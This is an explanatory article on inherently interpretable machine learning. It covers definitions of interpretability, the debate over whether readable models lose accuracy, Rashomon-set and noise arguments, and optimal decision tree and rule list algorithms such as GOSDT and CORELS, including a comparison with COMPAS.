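# Inherently interpretable machine learning: how far data type and algorithm limit it

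## What it means for a model to be interpretable by construction

Inherently interpretable machine learning is the practice of building a predictive model so that people can read, from the model itself, how it reaches its outputs. The more common practice is to train whichever model predicts best, however complex, and then use a separate method to give some account of its behaviour. Readable models are an old idea. The first algorithm for decision trees, which are flow charts of simple tests, dates from 1963. But readable models became a subject of dispute once courts, hospitals and lenders began to rely on models that nobody could read. Some researchers hold that making a model readable usually reduces its accuracy. Others think it reduces accuracy little or not at all on most problems, and much of the disagreement depends on the kind of data involved.

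### Models and black boxes

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that takes an input x and returns a prediction. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the most common kind in practice, the training data are pairs of an input and its known answer, such as a CT scan and whether the patient had a tumour. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's answers come close to the known ones, and people then apply the function to new scans. Each measured input, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel, is called a feature.

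A linear model is about as simple as models get:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

Each feature x has a weight k, and the prediction y is the weighted sum plus a baseline a₀. A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to the result and passes it to the next layer. A deep network has many layers and can have millions of weights, or billions in commercial systems. Anyone who holds the code can inspect every weight, but this is of limited help in understanding the model's predictions. Gambhir and colleagues compare this to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output a person could in principle work out from the code but in practice never does.

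Deep networks are therefore the standard example of a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that someone keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Better algorithms would not remove that secrecy, so the limits that data and algorithms set on interpretability concern only complexity.

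### Explaining a model after the fact

A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged and adds a second method, often a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, one could use the explanation instead. This is slightly overstated, since a partial explanation can be true of what it covers, but another objection does not depend on it. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history only. In the data sets Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the model's predictions quite well. It would then "explain" a prediction by a feature the model does not use.

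The example exposes a weakness in how researchers score explanations. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as how accurately the simpler model reproduces the black box's outputs. An explanation can score well on that measure and still be unfaithful, because two models can produce the same outputs through different computations.

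Other explanations are faithful but incomplete. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a network's output depends on. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare it to an estate agent who says only that a house's price comes from the roof and the backyard. An interpretable agent would present comparable houses and show how their roofs and backyards led to the price.

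In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton warns that post-hoc methods can mislead but notes that they don't reduce predictive performance, because the original model stays in place. He adds that human explanations are also post-hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain the decision by another.

### Three senses of transparency

The same article contains the most widely used breakdown of what "readable" could mean. Lipton complains that authors call their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and he distinguishes three senses.

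Simulatability is the strictest standard. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Rudin's 2018 paper prints a complete model that meets this standard, which the CORELS algorithm produced from criminal records in Florida. The model checks three conditions in order and predicts arrest within two years as soon as one is met: the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A 22-year-old with two priors fails the first condition and meets the second, so the model predicts arrest without checking the third.

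Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive meaning of its own. One example is the five-line score sheet in Rudin's paper for the risk of arrest within three years of release. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, 1 to 50% and 2 to 73.1%. Someone who disagrees with the score can identify the specific line they dispute. Lipton nevertheless cautions against trusting the parts too readily, because the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age or immune deficiency.

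Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Least squares fits a straight line y = a + kx to points by choosing the a and k that minimize the total squared error. The graph of that error against a and k is a bowl with one lowest point, as long as the x values are not all the same, so training provably has a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning's training procedures work well but have no such guarantee, so people cannot say in advance that they will work on a new problem.

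Later writers have used these terms differently. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) nest the three senses, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a training procedure about which nobody can prove anything can still produce a short rule list. The nesting makes more sense if algorithmic transparency means that the path from input to output can be inspected, as it does in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa and colleagues, 2026).

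Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself, which complicates the usual ranking of models by interpretability. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Linear models also tend to need heavily hand-engineered features to compete with deep networks, and those features no longer mean anything to a reader.

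### Interpretability as a set of constraints

Because interpretability has no single definition, Rudin lets the definition vary by domain. She calls a model interpretable if it obeys constraints, drawn from its domain, that make it easier for people to understand. A hospital might require that predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises. For a table of patient data, one might require sparsity, which means using few features, rules or terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't suit photographs, since using only four pixels would not make an image classifier readable. New domains bring new definitions, and the company Guide Labs has its own for language models.

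Rudin and colleagues write the idea as a training objective:

minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

F is the family of models the algorithm may choose from, such as all decision trees, and f is one member of it. The zᵢ are the n training examples. Loss measures how badly f does on one example, so the first term is the average error. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read. Any model that violates the constraint is excluded, however accurate it is. C sets the trade-off between error and readability, and the user can choose it by preference or by testing several values on held-out data.

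An invented example shows the effect of C. Let the loss be the share of training cases a tree gets wrong, and let the penalty be its number of leaves, the end points where it makes a prediction. One tree has eight leaves and gets 20% wrong, and another has five leaves and gets 22% wrong. With C at 0.01, their totals are 0.28 and 0.27, so the smaller tree is chosen. Lowering C to 0.001 changes the totals to 0.208 and 0.225, so the larger tree is chosen instead. When C is 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the total only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases.

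The penalty in the formula can never lower the error on the training data below what the algorithm could reach without it, but it does not necessarily make the model less accurate on new cases. A larger model may have fitted accidents of the training data that a smaller one did not. Solving the formula also does not guarantee a readable model. Rudin and colleagues say only that well-designed constraints generally help to find one.

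Constraints also differ in how much of a model they make understandable. Rudin and colleagues call a model fully interpretable if people can understand its whole calculation, as with a sparse tree or a sparse linear model. They call it partly interpretable if people can follow only some of the calculations, or can understand the predictions without understanding the model. For example, if a network's only constraint is that its risk estimate must rise with blood pressure, people know the direction of that effect but not how the rest of the network works. Rudin and colleagues generally prefer full interpretability for tabular data, but for images they settle for networks that show some of their intermediate steps.

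Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reserve "inherently interpretable" for algorithms whose output is readable by nature: linear models, decision trees, and additive models, which sum separate curves, one per feature. Models that become readable only through deliberate intervention in their design form a separate class, which they call "ante-hoc" methods. Their example is the concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts (wing colour, beak shape) through which a network's prediction must pass. The boundary between the two classes is not firm, since Mumuni and Mumuni also point out that the weights of a linear model no longer show what each feature contributes when features overlap, and that a tree with hundreds of leaves needs pruning before anyone can follow it. Under Rudin's definition, choosing a tree is already a constraint, and both classes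 count as inherently interpretable.

### Tables and raw data

The choice of constraints depends first on whether individual features are meaningful. In tabular data they are, since each column, such as age or number of past strokes, is a useful predictor on its own. In raw data, such as images, sound recordings and text, a single pixel, sample or word carries almost no information. A model of raw data therefore cannot be decomposable in Lipton's sense at the level of its inputs, because the weight on a single pixel has no useful interpretation.

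Rudin and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for matching models to data. Decision trees, rule lists and rule sets suit tables without too much noise or systematic bias, especially when the features are categorical and interact in complicated ways, more than two at a time. Scoring systems suit the same sort of table in medicine and criminal justice, where people may have to memorise the model. Additive models suit continuous features that interact at most in pairs, and they do well on large collections of medical records. Case-based reasoning, which compares a new case with stored ones, works on any type of data, though the methods differ by type. For raw inputs such as images, time series and text, Rudin and colleagues recommend disentangled neural networks, whose designers try to give each kind of information its own place inside the network.

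Whether data counts as tabular or raw depends partly on how it has been prepared. This scheme lists medical records both as data well suited to additive models and as an example of raw data. A column of blood-pressure readings is tabular, while a nurse's typed notes are raw until someone converts them into columns.

### The dispute over accuracy

The belief that readable models predict less well dates back at least to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the American defence research agency, describes an "inherent tension" in which the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The programme's best-known figure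 plots learning performance against explainability, with neural networks and decision trees towards opposite ends.

Later surveys have repeated the idea. Mumuni and Mumuni write that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises, but concede that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Gambhir and colleagues argue more carefully that the fundamental drawback of an interpretable model is lower expressivity, meaning that it can represent a smaller range of functions. That is hard to deny, but it reduces accuracy only if the pattern in the data lies outside that range.

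Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She objects that DARPA's graph of it is not based on data and has no units on its axes, and Gunning and Aha (2019) do call it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Rudin and her colleagues maintain that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" when the whole process of working with data is considered, in which people read a model, find and fix mistakes in the data, and retrain. They grant that sparsity nearly always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models.

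In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin ties the claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Noise tends to enlarge the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one, and a large set is likely to contain a simple model. She also thinks Breiman saw a dilemma because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and decision trees that 1980s computers could not optimise.

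The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, since "usually" and "not in general" can both be true. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) leans against Rudin, arguing that an accurate black box with explanations attached can be the better choice. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the drawback may be labour, because a readable model that matches a black box takes a good deal of specialist work to set up. Rudin has said much the same about the effort, and considers it worthwhile when the stakes are high.

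Rudin's position is most open to challenge on images and text. She and her colleagues claim that interpretable networks match black boxes even on hard image benchmarks, but those networks are interpretable only in the partial sense. A reader who insists on following the whole calculation could accept all of those results and still say that the networks give up some interpretability to handle raw data.

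## Properties of data that allow or prevent a simple model

Tables and pictures differ in what a single feature means, how many features a model needs at once, how strongly those features interact and how noisy the labels are. They also differ in whether the label can stay the same when every feature changes. These properties don't always occur together, and some tables have the ones that make pictures hard for a simple model. Most of the theory about simple models concerns noise, but noise does little to help a simple model if the inputs are raw.

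### Why moving a digit defeats a short rule

A column headed "age" holds an age in every row, so the test "over 60" means the same thing in every row. In an image, the brightness of the pixel in row 10, column 14 has no fixed meaning, because what that pixel shows depends on where the object lies.

A small shift can change many of an image's pixel values without changing what people see in it. For example, a handwritten 1 might be an upright stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right would change 20 pixels from dark to light and another 20 from light to dark. If it moved two pixels, it would share no dark pixels with the original. People would still read a 1 in both cases. Tables have no equivalent, since moving a patient's age into the blood-pressure column would change what the number means.

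A simplified task shows how this affects a short model. Suppose each picture on the same grid contains one line, a single pixel wide, that fills a random column or a random row, and the model must tell upright lines from level ones. Any given pixel is dark in 1 of 28 upright pictures and 1 of 28 level ones, so by itself it carries no information about the answer. A decision tree that tests five pixels in one row gets about 59% of pictures right, compared with 50% for guessing. A tree that is always right must test at least 28 pixels on some pictures, because if it has tested fewer and all were light, at least one whole row and one whole column remain untested, and the line could be in either. With a feature for whether the dark region is taller than it is wide, one test would be enough, so the difficulty comes from describing the pictures by their pixels.

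A sparse model works on tabular data if a few columns carry most of the information. But if the label depends slightly on each of 500 measurements, a model that uses five of them ignores nearly all the relevant information.

Interactions between features can also prevent a simple model. Suppose each of two medicines cures an illness by itself, but they cancel out if a patient takes both. A score sheet that adds points for each medicine cannot represent this, because if either one gets enough points to predict a cure, the two together get even more. A small decision tree can represent it, but k interacting yes/no features can create up to 2ᵏ cases, which is 8 for three features and 1,024 for ten. In the worst case, the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is even (parity), and a model needs every feature to predict it.

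Label noise is common in records about people. Two people with the same criminal record may differ in whether the police arrest them again, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Pictures of objects have very little of this noise. In Rudin's example, an image that contains a chair always contains a chair.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the effect to argue that simple, accurate models often exist. In symbols, the Rashomon set of a class of models F is

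R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses, such as 0.01 for one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. For a finite class, it is the share of models that are nearly as good as the best.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 100 patients, with 25 in each of four groups: non-smokers aged 60 or under, smokers aged 60 or under, non-smokers over 60, and smokers over 60. A model predicts "ill" or "well" for each group, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible models, few enough to count by hand. Six are simple, meaning they use at most one of the two features. In hospital A, the numbers of patients who fall ill in the four groups are 5, 13, 13 and 20. In hospital B, nobody in the first group falls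 ill and everybody in the other three does.

| Patients for whom the model predicts illness | Features used | Errors in hospital A | Errors in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers and everyone over 60 | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Everyone over 60 | 1 | 35 | 25 |
| Smokers | 1 | 35 | 25 |
| Only smokers over 60 | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Everyone | 0 | 49 | 25 |

With θ at 0.02, the Rashomon set in hospital A contains 4 of the 16 models, the first four in the table, so the ratio is 25%. Two of these four models are simple. In hospital B, the set contains only the best model, which needs both features, so choosing a simple model means accepting 25 errors.

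Semenova and her co-authors generalise this with a complex class of models and a simple class inside it. Suppose the simple class were drawn at random from the complex one. The larger the Rashomon ratio, the more likely the draw is to include a good model. Their guarantee is that the best simple model's training error differs from the lowest true error in the complex class by at most the margin plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a simple class of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If 5% are good, 104 models are enough, but if only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156.

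Simple models are not chosen at random in practice, and Semenova and colleagues call the random draw artificial. They also prove a version of the result without it. This version requires that the loss change smoothly between nearby models and that every good complex model have a simple model within some distance δ. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The result depends mainly on the second requirement, because even a large Rashomon set can miss the simple models if they all lie in one corner of the complex class, as the paper illustrates.

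The guarantee for random draws is also hard to apply because it uses error on new cases, which nobody can compute exactly. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect sign. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a data set without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is worth the effort. This sign is useful but can mislead, because algorithms can also perform equally well when they all miss the same pattern.

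A simple model from the Rashomon set may still be worse in other respects. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) find in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single sparse model reveals little about its training data but is easy to attack. For example, changing one yes/no feature per case can make a rule list with one-condition rules much less accurate. An organisation that holds many good models can switch to another after an attack, but the more of them it discloses, the more of the training data an outsider can reconstruct.

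### Why noise favours simple models

Let L be a model's error on correct labels, and suppose that each label then flips with probability r. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or if it was right before and the label flipped:

noisy error = (1 − r)L + r(1 − L) = r + (1 − 2r)L

If r is 0.2, a model with 10% error on the correct labels has 26% error on the noisy ones, and a model with 15% has 29%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so with θ at 3 points, the Rashomon set includes models that are up to 5 points worse than the best on the correct labels. The 5-point gap would shrink to 1 point at r = 0.4 and disappear at r = 0.5.

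Under the formula, label noise narrows the accuracy gap between two models but never changes which is better, so a person with unlimited data would still prefer the more accurate one. The real gap depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks mistyped some labels, the better model still gets 5 more people in every 100 right, although the measured gap is only 3 points. If the outcomes themselves are partly random, no cleaner label exists, and the real gap is 3 points.

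In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that random flips also increase the variance of a model's loss. For a model that is either right or wrong on each case, the variance is L(1 − L), which is largest when L is one half. In the example above, the better model's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. On 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of its measured error rises from 0.95 to 1.39 percentage points while the gap between the models falls from 5 points to 3, so a real difference is harder to detect.

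Greater variance also makes overfitting more likely. The paper bounds how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error, and the main term of the bound is

√(2σ² log(|R|/δ) / n)

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, |R| is the number of good models, n is the number of training cases and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If σ² roughly doubles, as in the example, the term rises by nearly half.

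The rest of the argument assumes that when complex models overfit, performing much worse on held-out data than in training, a sensible analyst moves to a smaller class of models, such as shallower trees. The Rashomon ratio tends to be higher in that class, because allowing deeper trees adds bad models faster than good ones. The 2019 argument then suggests that some even simpler model will also do well.

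Semenova and colleagues tested the steps separately. When they added label noise to four real data sets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened, and cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) selected shallower trees. Across 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or more features. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, the total number of good trees of depth four rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is supported mostly by these experiments, because they have no lower bound on how much the sets must grow. Their results mainly concern error measured by whether each prediction is right or wrong. With a loss that penalizes large errors heavily, a single outlier could determine which models belong to the set.

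"Simpler" is also relative in this argument. Noise might lead an analyst to use 300 boosted trees instead of 1,000, but 300 is still too many for anyone to read. The need to simplify also weakens as the dataset grows, because the overfitting term shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Rudin saw the effect in a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Her team had electrical records going back to the 1880s and trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. Boosting and support vector machines, which are more complex methods, did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. But the engineers could read the linear model, and their comments helped the team fix the data, which improved accuracy.

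Rudin concludes that neural networks dominate vision and language because those problems have little noise, and that they can't make comparable gains on many noisy problems. This explains a good deal, but language fits the explanation poorly. Many different words can follow the same half-sentence, so next-word prediction is noisy, yet very large networks still dominate it. The explanation omits a condition that Rudin includes in her own statement of the theory. The simple class must be able to represent the good complex models well enough, and noise does not guarantee that it can.

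### When a restriction costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) avoid defining interpretability in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assume only that someone can sort the models in a class H into interpretable and non-interpretable ones without looking at the training data. Requiring interpretability then means choosing the model with the lowest training error from the interpretable subset H_I instead of from all of H.

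A trained model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which even unlimited data could not reduce. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model in the class because the training data are limited. Restricting the class from H to a subset H_I can never lower approximation error, because H contains every model in H_I. It often lowers estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. The restriction improves accuracy only if it lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

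The same pair of classes can produce all three outcomes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the best model in H has 10% error and the best interpretable one has 14%. Suppose also that with 1,000 training cases, the estimation error is 8 points for H and 2 points for the interpretable class, and that both fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, as in the standard bounds.

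| Training cases | Error without the restriction | Error with the restriction | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 8 = 18% | 14 + 2 = 16% | Lowers error by 2 points |
| 2,250 | 10 + 5.3 = 15.3% | 14 + 1.3 = 15.3% | No change |
| 100,000 | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8% | 14 + 0.2 = 14.2% | Raises error by 3.4 points |

The restriction is also harmless, however large the dataset, if H_I contains a model as good as the best in H. The Rashomon argument is meant to show that it does. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) makes the same point in terms of sets, arguing that a trade-off arises only if the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Noise favors the restricted class in both columns of the table, because it reduces the difference in approximation error and makes overfitting worse.

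Both sides can therefore cite real results. A small model may be as accurate as any other on a few thousand noisy medical records, but less accurate than larger models on millions of clean images. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point about the conflicting literature, though their analysis can't predict which case applies to a new data set because nobody knows the approximation errors beforehand.

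Low noise also puts simple models at a disadvantage in another way. If a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can fall in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures how flexible the class is and m is the number of training cases. For example, with 100,000 training cases and ignoring constants, a complex class with C = 1,000 that contains a nearly perfect model has an estimation error of about 1%, compared with 2.2% for a simple class with C = 50 that does not contain one. The complex class then has both lower approximation error and lower estimation error.

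Even when a good interpretable model exists, it can be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "smokes and is over 60, or has diabetes and is under 40, or has had a stroke". Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form in a reasonable time, even if one exists. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm may write the same rule as a list of three-part "or" conditions, all of which must hold. With 20 yes/no features there are up to 64,000 such conditions, so the result may be far too long to read. This form also needs more training data in the worst case.

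### Where the arguments stop

A task such as recognising digits has few of the properties that help a simple model. There is little noise to narrow the gap between a simple model and the best one, training data are often plentiful, and short rules about pixels approximate the right answer poorly. Even with added noise, a large gap would remain. In the task with upright and level lines, the five-pixel tree is wrong on 41% of pictures, while a perfect model exists. Flipping a fifth of the labels would reduce the gap only from 41 points to about 25.

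In the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues collect, the guarantees weaken quickly as features are added. One result covers models that divide the inputs into N regions and predict a constant in each, as a decision tree does. For a smooth target with d features, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many regions. That factor is 8 for three features and 1,024 for ten, and for the 784 pixels of a small digit image it has 237 digits. A particular problem can need far fewer regions, but the theory gives no reason to expect a small tree over pixels to work.

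In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a decision tree must be to match a true rule when there is no noise and each branch may use only tests from a given set of simple tests. They prove that exactly one of three cases holds. In the first, there are some data on which no tree of any size can match the rule closely. In the second, trees can match the rule as closely as one likes, but there is no general limit on their depth. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for all data and every level of accuracy.

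Their example is a rule that asks whether a point lies inside a circle. No tree that tests only the point's height can express this rule, because points inside and outside the circle can have the same height. A tree that tests points against straight lines at any angle can work, but it should need more tests as the data lie closer to the edge of the circle. If there is a gap in the data around the edge, a polygon that fits in the gap separates the points perfectly, so a fixed depth is enough. Whether a simple model exists therefore depends heavily on which tests are available, just as the line task became easy once the model could compare height with width. Bressan and colleagues do not consider how hard the tree is to find, and a fixed depth may still be too deep for anyone to read.

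In the preprint *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, Kriuk (2026) considers constraints on the shape of a model's response, such as a requirement that predicted risk never fall as a measurement rises. A model that ignores the measurement automatically meets this requirement, so the constraint can't reduce the best achievable performance by more than removing the measurement would.

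Kriuk tested this on 26,681 wildfire records, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights each severity class equally. Removing four weather features lowered the score by 0.043, and constraining their effects lowered it by 0.018. The drops were small partly because the model could use map coordinates in place of the weather features. In another comparison, the same constraints lowered the score by 0.047 with the coordinates and by 0.347 without them. A small reported drop may therefore reflect redundant features rather than a harmless constraint. The loss from removing the constrained features is not a useful bound if the constraint covers every pixel of an image, because a model that ignores every pixel can only guess.

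*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the smallest error an explanation of a model can have when the explanation's complexity is capped. This error measures how well a simple function can imitate one particular complex model, so it is not a limit on interpretability in general. If the Rashomon set is large, a different model may predict the data equally well and be much easier to describe. Such a model is less likely to exist for raw data with little noise.

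Researchers who want interpretable models of raw data therefore tend to stop requiring that the model be small. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the Rashomon idea to large networks, many of which can perform equally well while working differently inside. Its method constrains training so that the set of concepts, and the way the model attributes its outputs to them, stay the same across training runs, although the parameters still differ.

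## Decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems

Researchers who want a small model for tabular data usually choose a decision tree, rule list or scoring system. People wrote models of all three kinds by hand before programs could learn them from data. Criminologists, for example, have used point scores to predict parole violations since the 1920s. Small models that programs learn have a reputation for poor accuracy, partly because of how the programs search for them.

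### Growing a tree one split at a time

CART, which dates from 1984, is the best-known program for growing decision trees. It starts with all the training cases in one group and tries every available test, such as "over 60?" or "smoker?". It keeps the test that splits the cases into the two groups least mixed in outcome. It then repeats this within each group until the groups are nearly pure or too small to split. Finally, it prunes lower branches that add little accuracy.

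This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the step that looks best each time and never goes back to change an earlier one. It can go wrong with the two medicines from the previous section, which each cure an illness alone but cancel out when taken together. Suppose there are 100 patients, in four equal groups that took neither medicine, only the first, only the second, or both. Only the 50 who took exactly one recover. A tree that tests for the first medicine and then the second needs four leaves and makes no mistakes.

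A greedy program won't find the tree that tests only the two medicines if sex looks even slightly informative. Half the patients who took the first medicine recover, and so do half of those who didn't, so testing for it seems useless. The same is true of the second. If 27 of the 50 women recover and 23 of the 50 men, the program splits by sex first. It then has to test both medicines on each side, which makes eight leaves. Pruning can't fix this, because the useless test is at the top and all the branches below it are needed.

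Rudin and colleagues show a similar failure on Monk 2, a standard artificial data set. CART's tree has 16 leaves and classifies 75.7% of the training cases and 69.4% of the test cases correctly. A nine-leaf tree gets 81.1% and 73.2% right. Anyone who compared a neural network only with CART's tree would underestimate how accurate decision trees can be, because CART's search missed the better tree.

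### Searching for the best small tree

The nine-leaf tree came from a program called GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"), which Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) present in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. It looks for the tree with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the charge per leaf, called C in the first section. A split replaces one leaf with two, so at a λ of 0.01 it lowers the total only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. On a table of 6,907 people, that means at least 70 people.

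This test applies to the last split on a branch. A split higher up can be worth making even if it corrects nothing by itself, as long as the splits below it correct enough cases to outweigh the penalty for the extra leaves. In the medicine example, the first split corrects no cases, but the complete tree corrects 50% of them, and its three extra leaves add a penalty of 0.03.

With 20 yes/no features, there are about 758 million ways to choose which feature to test at each branch of a tree with three tests on every path, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways with four. GOSDT avoids building most of these trees by proving that they can't beat the best one found so far.

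Suppose that the best tree so far has a total of 0.25, with λ at 0.01, and that GOSDT has a partial tree in which some leaves are fixed and others may still be split. The errors in the fixed leaves are permanent, and the number of leaves can only grow. If the partial tree has six leaves and its fixed leaves get 20% of all cases wrong, every tree that extends it has a total of at least 0.20 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.26, so GOSDT can discard them all without evaluating them. Even if the partial tree's bound were 0.245, any extension would add at least one leaf and bring the total to at least 0.255, which is still above 0.25.

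Other bounds follow from the same formula:

- A tree with more than 25 leaves would cost more than 0.25 in charges alone, so it can't win even if it makes no errors.
- If a leaf's mistakes amount to less than 1% of all cases, splitting it once can't pay, because even a perfect split would correct less than the charge.
- If 30 people have identical entries in the table and 10 of them have a different outcome from the rest, every tree gets at least 10 of them wrong. GOSDT can count those errors before it builds anything.

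GOSDT also avoids solving the same problem twice. The best way to split a group depends only on who is in it. "Over 60, then smoker" selects the same people as "smoker, then over 60", so GOSDT stores one answer for both. When the lower bound equals the total of the best tree found, GOSDT has proved that no better tree exists. If the user stops it early, it reports how large the remaining gap could be. The proof covers only the training data, so it does not guarantee that the tree will be the best on new cases.

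These bounds work well on many real tables, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. The running time often grows exponentially with the number of features. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features for about ten minutes of computing. Extra cases add less to the running time than extra features do, and Lin and colleagues report that GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of cases.

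Continuous measurements make the search much larger. A blood-pressure column with 100 different values allows 99 cut-offs, each of which becomes a yes/no feature. Some programs save time by skipping any cut-off between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

Later programs are faster but less certain to find the best tree. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a method that first trains a larger model made of many small trees, then uses it to guess parts of the answer, such as which cut-offs are worth trying. A wrong guess can exclude the best tree. On criminal records and credit data, the method ran faster than a commercial program for optimal trees and did about as well on test cases. The commercial program's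 larger trees fitted the training data better but did no better on the test data.

In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar and colleagues search thoroughly near the top of the tree and split greedily near the leaves. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than a full search and loses almost no accuracy. Thorough search matters more near the top because a bad split there affects everything below it, while a bad split near the leaves affects only a small group. Faster search lets people find near-optimal trees on larger tables, but it can't shrink a tree that is already optimal for its data and complexity penalty.

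### Rule lists and the COMPAS comparison

A rule list is a tree with only one long branch. There are far fewer rule lists than trees of the same depth, so the search is easier. The CORELS program, described in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), solved this search problem before GOSDT existed. It minimises the same kind of total as GOSDT, but with a penalty for each rule instead of each leaf.

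Angelino and colleagues tested their algorithm on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They ran ten rounds of cross-validation, each testing on a different tenth of the records. With a penalty of 0.005 per rule, seven of the ten runs produced nearly the same list as in the first section. The list from these seven runs predicts a new charge for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 (21 to 23 in the earlier list) with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

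| | CORELS | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on test cases | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation across the ten tests | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
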